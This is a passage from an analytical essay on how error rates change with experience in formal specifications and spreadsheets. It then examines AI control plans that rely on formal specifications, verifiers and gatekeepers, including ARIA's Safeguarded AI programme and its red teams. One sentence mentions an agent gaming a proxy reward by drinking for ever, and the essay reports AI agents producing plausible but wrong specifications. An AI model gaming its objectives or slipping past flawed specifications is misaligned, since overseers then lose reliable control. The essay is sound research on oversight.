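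A later method for nuclear plants, SPAR-H, allows for larger effects. In the worksheets that Kelly and Boring include, the basic error rate is 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. Low experience or training multiplies the diagnosis rate by 10 and the action rate by 3, while high experience halves both. People with low experience are therefore assigned 20 times the error rate of people with high experience for diagnosis, and 6 times for action. The worksheets do not specify how little experience counts as low. Having no written procedure multiplies either rate by 50, so in this method a written procedure can matter more than experience.

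Boring and Blackman explain that SPAR-H's multipliers came from Swain and Guttmann's method and other sources where possible, and otherwise from expert judgement, so SPAR-H is not independent evidence against the ratio of 2. The experiments in this area are better evidence, and several have found ratios well above 2 in comparisons that included beginners. Panko's broader point holds, since experienced people in the spreadsheet experiments still made errors often, but the nuclear tables do not establish that experience can at most halve the error rate.

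### A learning curve with a floor

Learning is probably more gradual than a single step at six months. A simple formula for a learning curve with a floor is

`E(t) = F + (S − F) × 0.5^(t/h)`

where *E*(*t*) is the error rate after practising for time *t*, *S* is the beginner's error rate and *F* is the error floor. Practice can remove only the difference between *S* and *F*, and *h* is the time it takes to halve that difference.

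In an invented example, slips and lapses affect 1.5% of the elements in a model however long the author has practised. Misunderstandings affect another 2.5% in a familiar notation and 20% in an unfamiliar one. Practice halves both misunderstanding rates every three months. After six months, the error rate in the familiar notation is 1.5 + 2.5 × 0.5², or about 2.1%.

| Practice | Familiar notation | Unfamiliar notation |
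|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 21.5% |
| 3 months | 2.8% | 11.5% |
| 6 months | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 year | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A beginner's error rate is 1.9 times that of someone with six months of practice in the familiar notation and 3.3 times in the unfamiliar one, although people learn equally fast in both and reach the same minimum rate. Much of the variation between studies could arise this way, because novices in Alloy or Z had more notation left to learn than spreadsheet novices. The example also fits the finding that developers with more than three years of experience recorded about as many coding defects as those with less. Even after five years of practice, a model with 50 elements would have a 53% chance of containing an error if errors were independent.

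The results are consistent with a floor on error rates but do not prove that one exists. If errors instead fell by 10% every time experience doubled, improvement would never stop, and someone with eight years of experience would make 27% fewer errors than someone with one year. Most of the experiments are too small to distinguish such slow improvement from none.

Changing the task can lower the minimum error rate for novices and experts alike. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator facing a row of identical controls picks the wrong one 0.3% of the time. In their judgement, grouping the controls by function would cut this rate to a third, and drawing lines on the panel to show how the parts connect would halve it again. Together, the two changes would cut errors to a sixth, a larger reduction than their multipliers give for experience at the same level of stress. Similarly, in Z, rewriting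 a rule in a more direct form was predicted to help a novice more than becoming an expert would.

### Learning about the problem instead of the tool

The learning curve describes how error rates might level off but doesn't explain why. One reason may be that spreadsheet users learn about their business problem and not about programming, a point Grossman takes from Weinberg. Field research by Bonnie Nardi, which Grossman cites, supports this. It found that spreadsheet users picked up new programming ideas very slowly but got a lot of useful work done with the few they had.

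If this is right, instruction should reduce errors more than hours of use do. In Kruck's experiment, students who received specific advice made fewer errors than the control group. Dieste and colleagues found that academic experience, but not years in industry, predicted better programs. The large gains in formal notations are also consistent with this, since people learning LTL or Z usually study the notation itself.

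The results for professional programmers are harder to explain. Weinberg's professional stops to learn from every difficulty and should therefore keep improving, yet in the developers' exercise records, more than three years of experience brought no clear benefit. Grossman allows for many people between amateur and professional, and separates time spent programming from time spent learning to program better. Perhaps many paid programmers are amateurs in the sense that they spend little time learning to program better. This explanation is hard to test without measuring how people learn separately from how well they perform. Grossman calls for a test of spreadsheet programming ability.

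Grossman's explanation also starts from the claim that experience does not matter in spreadsheets, which may be stronger than the experiments support. One of the paper's three studies found a moderate improvement, although it was not statistically significant.

### Errors that nobody points out

People may also fail to learn because they never find out that they were wrong. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, proposed two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and people must have enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues.

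A formal notation easily meets the regularity condition, because its symbols always follow the same rules. Whether people get feedback depends on the error. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who puts a car key in upside down about once in a hundred attempts. The key will not go in, so the driver corrects the error every time. Similarly, the software rejects a misspelled operator in a specification. But a formula that is too permissive may never cause a visible problem, so the person who wrote it can repeat the error for years.

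If this explanation is right, experience should remove visible errors and leave hidden ones. Experience did help Alloy users and programming students much more with syntax, where the software reports errors, than with meaning or logic. Missing feedback might also help explain why participants familiar with formal methods were so confident in their STL judgements, whether or not they were right.

Experience also prevents fewer errors when people practise too rarely. Nuclear operators rehearsed emergencies on simulators during training but seldom afterwards. Swain and Guttmann expected their skills to decay without practice, and strongly disagreed with some plant staff who thought an operator remained highly skilled at a task even many months after performing it in the last training session. An engineer who writes one formal specification a year may have the same problem, despite a long career.

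Prompt feedback does not prevent every error, however. Multiplan users kept forgetting to switch to text mode, even though the program made the problem obvious. Compilers and tests also exposed many of the defects in the developers' exercises, but the more experienced developers recorded no fewer of them. When an error is quick to fix, people may learn to repair it rather than avoid it. This may be why the clerical experts spent less time on their errors without making fewer of them.

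### Working faster instead of more accurately

Experts may use their skill to work faster rather than to make fewer errors. Someone who once needed an hour to build a spreadsheet with two errors might learn to build it in half an hour, still with two errors. Employers notice the faster work immediately but may not notice the errors.

Highly skilled technicians at one plant took shortcuts with written procedures. Management required them to follow the procedures step by step and set severe penalties, such as loss of pay, for not doing so. Swain and Guttmann saw the technicians only glance at the procedures, which often lay open at the wrong page. The problem lessened only after the procedures were rewritten in fewer words. Swain and Guttmann also estimate that people use checklists properly, ticking each step before starting the next, only half the time, and some of their reviewers thought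 even this too optimistic. People who skip the ticking often think they are becoming more efficient.

The results on checking spreadsheets are mixed. In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people with spreadsheet expertise worked faster than novices but found no more formula errors, as this explanation predicts. But in Bishop and McDaid's study, professionals were both faster and more accurate than students.

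The fastest developers in the exercise records did not make more coding defects than the others, which suggests that speed is not the main cause of experts' errors. But this compares different people, so it does not show what would happen if the same developer slowed down. Researchers could test that by giving experts and novices the same generous amount of time and rewarding only accuracy. If experts had been trading accuracy for speed, their advantage in accuracy over novices should then grow.

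### Biases that survive training in logic

Some errors may come from habits of thought that training barely changes. Panko describes a puzzle that Kahneman made famous, which asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer ten cents, and this feels as certain to them as a right answer would. The correct answer is five cents, because a ten-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Most people who get it wrong know enough arithmetic to check their answer, so knowing more arithmetic would not help much.

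A classic test of logic uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the A and the 4 instead, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues reported that a term-long university course in logic hardly improved students' performance on such problems.

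Choosing the 7 requires the same reasoning as modus tollens, which trained Z users found harder than modus ponens. If biases cause such errors, experts should tend to make the same errors as each other, even when they know the rules. This is consistent with the engineers all making the same error when translating Z. Such biases would also explain why a specification can look right to several specialists, since they all think of runs that confirm it and miss the one that breaks it.

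But biases of this kind cannot explain the large differences between novices and experienced users, such as the gap on modus tollens in the Z model. Apart from differences in talent, practice with a particular notation may help in a way that a general logic course does not. Regular users of Z have seen the same patterns many times, while the card test uses an unfamiliar problem.

### How to tell the explanations apart

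These explanations can all be partly true because they concern different errors. Filling gaps in knowledge best explains the large early gains in formal notations, and missing feedback plausibly explains why some mistakes persist alongside slips and lapses. The evidence that experienced people trade accuracy for speed is weaker.

An experiment could separate some of these causes by giving experienced users of LTL several weeks of practice. One group would write formulas as usual. Another would also see, after each formula, a run that the formula wrongly allows or forbids, if one exists. Both groups would then write new formulas without help. If the second group made far fewer errors of meaning, a lack of feedback would partly explain why error rates seem to stop falling with experience. If both groups kept making the same errors, more practice of either kind would probably do little, and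 the time would be better spent changing the notation or adding another reader.

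## Plans that rely on experts to specify AI behaviour

Several plans for controlling advanced AI depend on formal specifications of what the AI may do. People who know temporal logic still get more than a quarter of short formulas wrong, so it matters who writes and checks these specifications. The main proposals do not leave this work to experts working alone, but they differ on how hard the work is.

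### Who would write the specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability of failure. The paper ranks ways of obtaining the specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want).

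| Level | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition |
| 2 | An AI interprets rules in ordinary language |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal rules use neural networks to represent some human concepts |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties, with great effort |

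The ranking assumes success, so it does not show that people writing by hand would make fewer errors than people auditing an AI's drafts. Dalrymple and colleagues also think society should ideally decide by collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would have AI find algorithms, write code and prove it correct, while humans remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They regarded the code and the proof as the two really hard steps. They called it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

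A simple version in LTL would be `G(login → valid)`. This formula is easy to write, but choosing what its terms refer to is harder. Suppose an employee logs in with a valid key on Monday, the company cancels the key on Tuesday, and the connection stays open all week. The formula still holds because the key was valid at login. Replacing `login` with `access`, meaning any use of the computer, fixes this problem but does not settle who decides that a key is valid.

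*Safeguarded AI* describes the largest practical test, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could work through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. The programme now builds tools for AI agents that write proofs and applies them to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects.

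In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore also developing ways for people to work out what they want, write specifications with AI, and audit the result. ARIA is funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to connect specifications with society's values.

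ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), asks for small teams that combine expertise in security, formal methods and AI-assisted engineering. It warns that a specification may be incomplete, so an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the system after every six weeks of building and proving. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that others can inspect them. One suggested project, on private networks, includes attackers who keep their access after the owner has cancelled it, as in the login example. Its specification covers how devices join, change keys and leave, but assumes that somebody has issued identities correctly.

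### The case for expert authors

If AI greatly reduces the work of producing proofs, organisations can devote their scarce expertise to the specification instead. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Experts who no longer have to do most of that work could spend months on a few pages of requirements. They would not have to trust the AI that found the proof, because a small program can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of only 300 lines. No such program can check whether a specification expresses what people want, so human judgement is most valuable for that task.

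A moderate difference in error rates also becomes large when every requirement has to be right. In the LTL survey by Greenman and colleagues, 47% of the formulas written by students were wrong, compared with 28% of those written by researchers. If errors are independent, researchers would get all ten of ten requirements right 3.7% of the time, about 21 times as often as students, who would do so 0.2% of the time. Neither figure is good enough without further checks.

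In some fields, specialists already write safety specifications routinely. Dalrymple and colleagues cite robots that must avoid collisions and controllers that must keep a drone within a safe region. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is easier to specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian than to define formally what it means for the car to recognise one.

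The best practical evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break the programme's formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Specialists can therefore specify some security properties well enough for software to withstand a serious attack. But a helicopter's control software has a much narrower task than a general-purpose AI, and the same article says that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

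### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that this success will extend to the most serious dangers. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies mainly to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's central objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that nobody can model the physical world, including people, well enough to guarantee what an AI will do in it.

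Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof based on it is valid, even though the model does not predict the actual temperature. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect models, although limits that are both true and useful may still be difficult to find. However, the specification can still be wrong. If the equipment becomes dangerous at 45 degrees and the specification allows anything below 50, the model can be right and the proof valid while the equipment is unsafe.

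Some dangers are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, which the world model would have to include. A rule against advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable AI optimises for it, much as the agent in the hunger game earned points by drinking for ever. Years of practice with temporal logic would not solve any of these problems.

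Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do or optimise, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to theirs. This is a reason not to reject their approach for another with the same problem, but it does not show that experts can write an adequate specification.

A dispute about machines that make DNA shows how a narrower rule can help. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Nobody, Omohundro adds, proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe.

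This makes the formal part much easier and gives the difficult judgement to biologists, who are better qualified to make it than logicians. But if the board mistakenly permits a dangerous sequence, or two harmless fragments that someone can join into a dangerous one, the proof will still succeed. A short list would also block useful sequences that the board had not yet examined.

Another comment on the same post complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it is necessary. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity makes its plan more feasible but narrower. ARIA excludes attacks such as tricking an employee or tampering with a supplier, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software,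 but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### An estimate for ten requirements

Suppose an expert writes a specification with ten requirements and has a 28% chance of getting each one wrong, which was the researchers' error rate in the LTL survey. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. A checker who finds and correctly repairs 60% of the errors lowers the rate per requirement to 0.28 × 0.4 = 11.2%, but the chance of at least one error is still about 70%.

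| Number of checks | 28% error rate | 10% error rate | 28%, with a quarter of errors hidden from all checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 65% | 96% |
| One | 70% | 34% | 70% |
| Two | 37% | 15% | 56% |
| Three | 17% | 6% | 52% |

The 28% may well be too high for everyday work, because the survey used questions that had already produced many misconceptions and gave participants no tools. The 10% column shows the results if the true rate were about a third as high. More specifications would also be entirely correct if errors were clustered. But the estimate leaves out any requirements that the author forgot to write down.

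The assumption that each check catches 60% of errors may be too optimistic. That figure is an average for people inspecting spreadsheets, and people reading STL specifications did much worse. If each check caught only 30% of the errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one error remained after three checks.

Checkers may also share the author's misconceptions. In the last column, all of them miss the same quarter of the errors, but each catches 80% of the others, so the first check still removes 60% overall. The second and third checks help much less than they would if the checkers were independent, and even a hundred more would leave the chance at about 52%. At that point, a checker with different training or a different method would be more useful than another colleague with the same background.

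### What logicians and safety engineers each lack

Suppose a factory robot needs a rule for its emergency stop button. A safety engineer might write that the robot stops after someone presses the button. A direct translation into LTL is

`G(press → F still)`

A logician should notice that this allows the robot to keep moving for an hour before it stops, and to start again a moment later. The safety engineer knows how quickly the robot must stop, and may also know that cutting the power would make its arm drop whatever it is carrying. The original sentence does not mention the load, so a logician could translate it perfectly and still produce an unsafe specification.

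*Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One speaker, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, questioned the common assumption that written requirements already contain the information needed to formalise them. In a study of search-and-rescue drone design, the designers relied on unwritten knowledge and reworded the problem repeatedly before its meaning became stable. ARIA similarly calls the operational knowledge of infrastructure operators and other users "essential to getting specifications right".

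Pairing the two kinds of expert therefore seems sensible, but the evidence that it works is indirect. In the experiment by Galletta and colleagues, the people who found the most errors were individuals with both accounting and spreadsheet expertise, not pairs of specialists. Students who built spreadsheets in pairs did only slightly better than students working alone. None of the experiments on formal specifications tested a logician working with a safety engineer.

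How the pair works together probably matters. If the logician explains the formula in English, the explanation may repeat any misunderstanding behind the formula. It would be safer for a program like PICK to show the engineer behaviour the formula permits, such as the robot stopping for a moment and then moving again. Pairing should help most with missing requirements and least with errors that both people would make, such as taking "eventually" to mean "soon".

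### Other ways to find a wrong requirement

As in the earlier example with 50 elements, checking can make up for some lack of expertise. If a check removed 60% of a student's errors, the chance of at least one error in ten requirements would be 88%, compared with 96% for an unchecked researcher. If the researcher's work were also checked, the chance would be 70%, so there is still good reason to use both expertise and checking.

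Different checks suit different errors, as the emergency stop shows.

| Remedy | Error it could reveal | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging example behaviours | The robot starts moving again | A dropped load, if the examples leave out the load |
| Automated checks of the rules | Two rules that contradict each other | No limit on the time before stopping |
| Comparing two separately written versions | A time limit that only one author included | The same error in both versions |
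| Review by another expert | No limit on the time before stopping | A misunderstanding shared with the author |
| Attacks by a red team | A dropped load | A rare failure that nobody tries to cause |

People can judge example behaviours without knowing the notation, but they do not always understand the examples. At Dagstuhl, Alcino Cunha described a large study of hints for students learning Alloy. Signs that some students struggled with the tool's counterexamples had prompted the study. According to Chechik and colleagues, only hints that gave the exact location of an error improved students' immediate performance, and no type of hint improved what they retained. Examples may therefore be more useful for checking a particular specification than for teaching people to write better ones. Although the participants were students, the result also casts some doubt on the idea that better feedback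 would stop experts from making errors.

Automated checks take little effort to run and are not subject to fatigue, so it makes sense to run them first. However, a general check would miss the flaw in the emergency stop rule, because the rule contradicts nothing and is not trivially true.

A second expert may be more useful writing the specification again independently than checking the first version. Software can compare two LTL formulas exactly and produce a run on which they differ, and a person can then judge whether that run should be allowed. If two researchers each made independent errors on 28% of requirements, both would be wrong on 7.8%. Some of those errors would differ, so the comparison would reveal them. If people settled every disagreement correctly, fewer than 7.8% of requirements would remain wrong, compared with 11.2% if a reader caught 60% of the errors in a single version.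 Shared misconceptions would weaken this advantage, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs.

A red team can find requirements that everyone forgot, because it attacks the system itself and does not have to follow the specification. Red teaming works best when people can agree on what counts as a successful attack, as they usually can in computer security. In ARIA's programme, the red team can watch the builders' work for all six weeks. This helps the team prepare attacks but might also lead it to adopt some of the builders' assumptions.

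### Specifications drafted by AI

AI can already draft many specifications. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, reports a 2026 test of the coding agent Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of program verification problems. The agent wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but the benchmark's scoring accepted only 81.3%. If ten independent requirements had these success rates, the chance of at least one error would be 11% by the first standard and 87% by the second. Researchers therefore need to agree on what counts as a correct specification before they compare AI with human experts.

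Experts may find it difficult to specify AI behaviour. The participants at Dagstuhl did not even agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of how a program or system should behave, while others included nearly everything software developers produce, even the code.

Castillo-Effen gave the drone problem to AI agents as well as to people. Chechik and colleagues report that the agents wrote specifications with correct syntax, but settled details too early, let errors of meaning spread, and changed the meaning of terms. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions" because they look like specifications but can't serve as them. AI has improved considerably since then, so these failures may now be less common, but they are still the type a human approver would find hardest to notice, because the text looks professional and the syntax is correct.

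Approving a draft is also much the same task as validating an STL specification, and participants in the experiment on that task often accepted rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Someone who only has to click "approve" may be an even weaker safeguard than those participants, who earned money for correct answers. It would be better to ask the approver to judge specific behaviours before seeing the draft, and then check whether the draft matches those judgements.

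Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. This would let a few experts examine many more possibilities than they could by hand. But if one model writes the specification, the program and the criticism, it may make the same wrong assumption in all three. Using a different model for the criticism should help, although models trained on similar material may share misconceptions, as human colleagues do.

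The choice of property also affects how much work the approver has. Specialists can define a general property once, such as never reading outside the permitted memory, and reuse it for many libraries. A property that describes what one library should compute needs its own specification, and someone who knows that library has to check it. Anthropic's work with its partner Theorem on 123 software libraries shows how much easier AI has made proof, but not whether Claude proved the right properties. To judge what such a set of proofs guarantees, users need to know who chose the properties and whether anyone else checked them.
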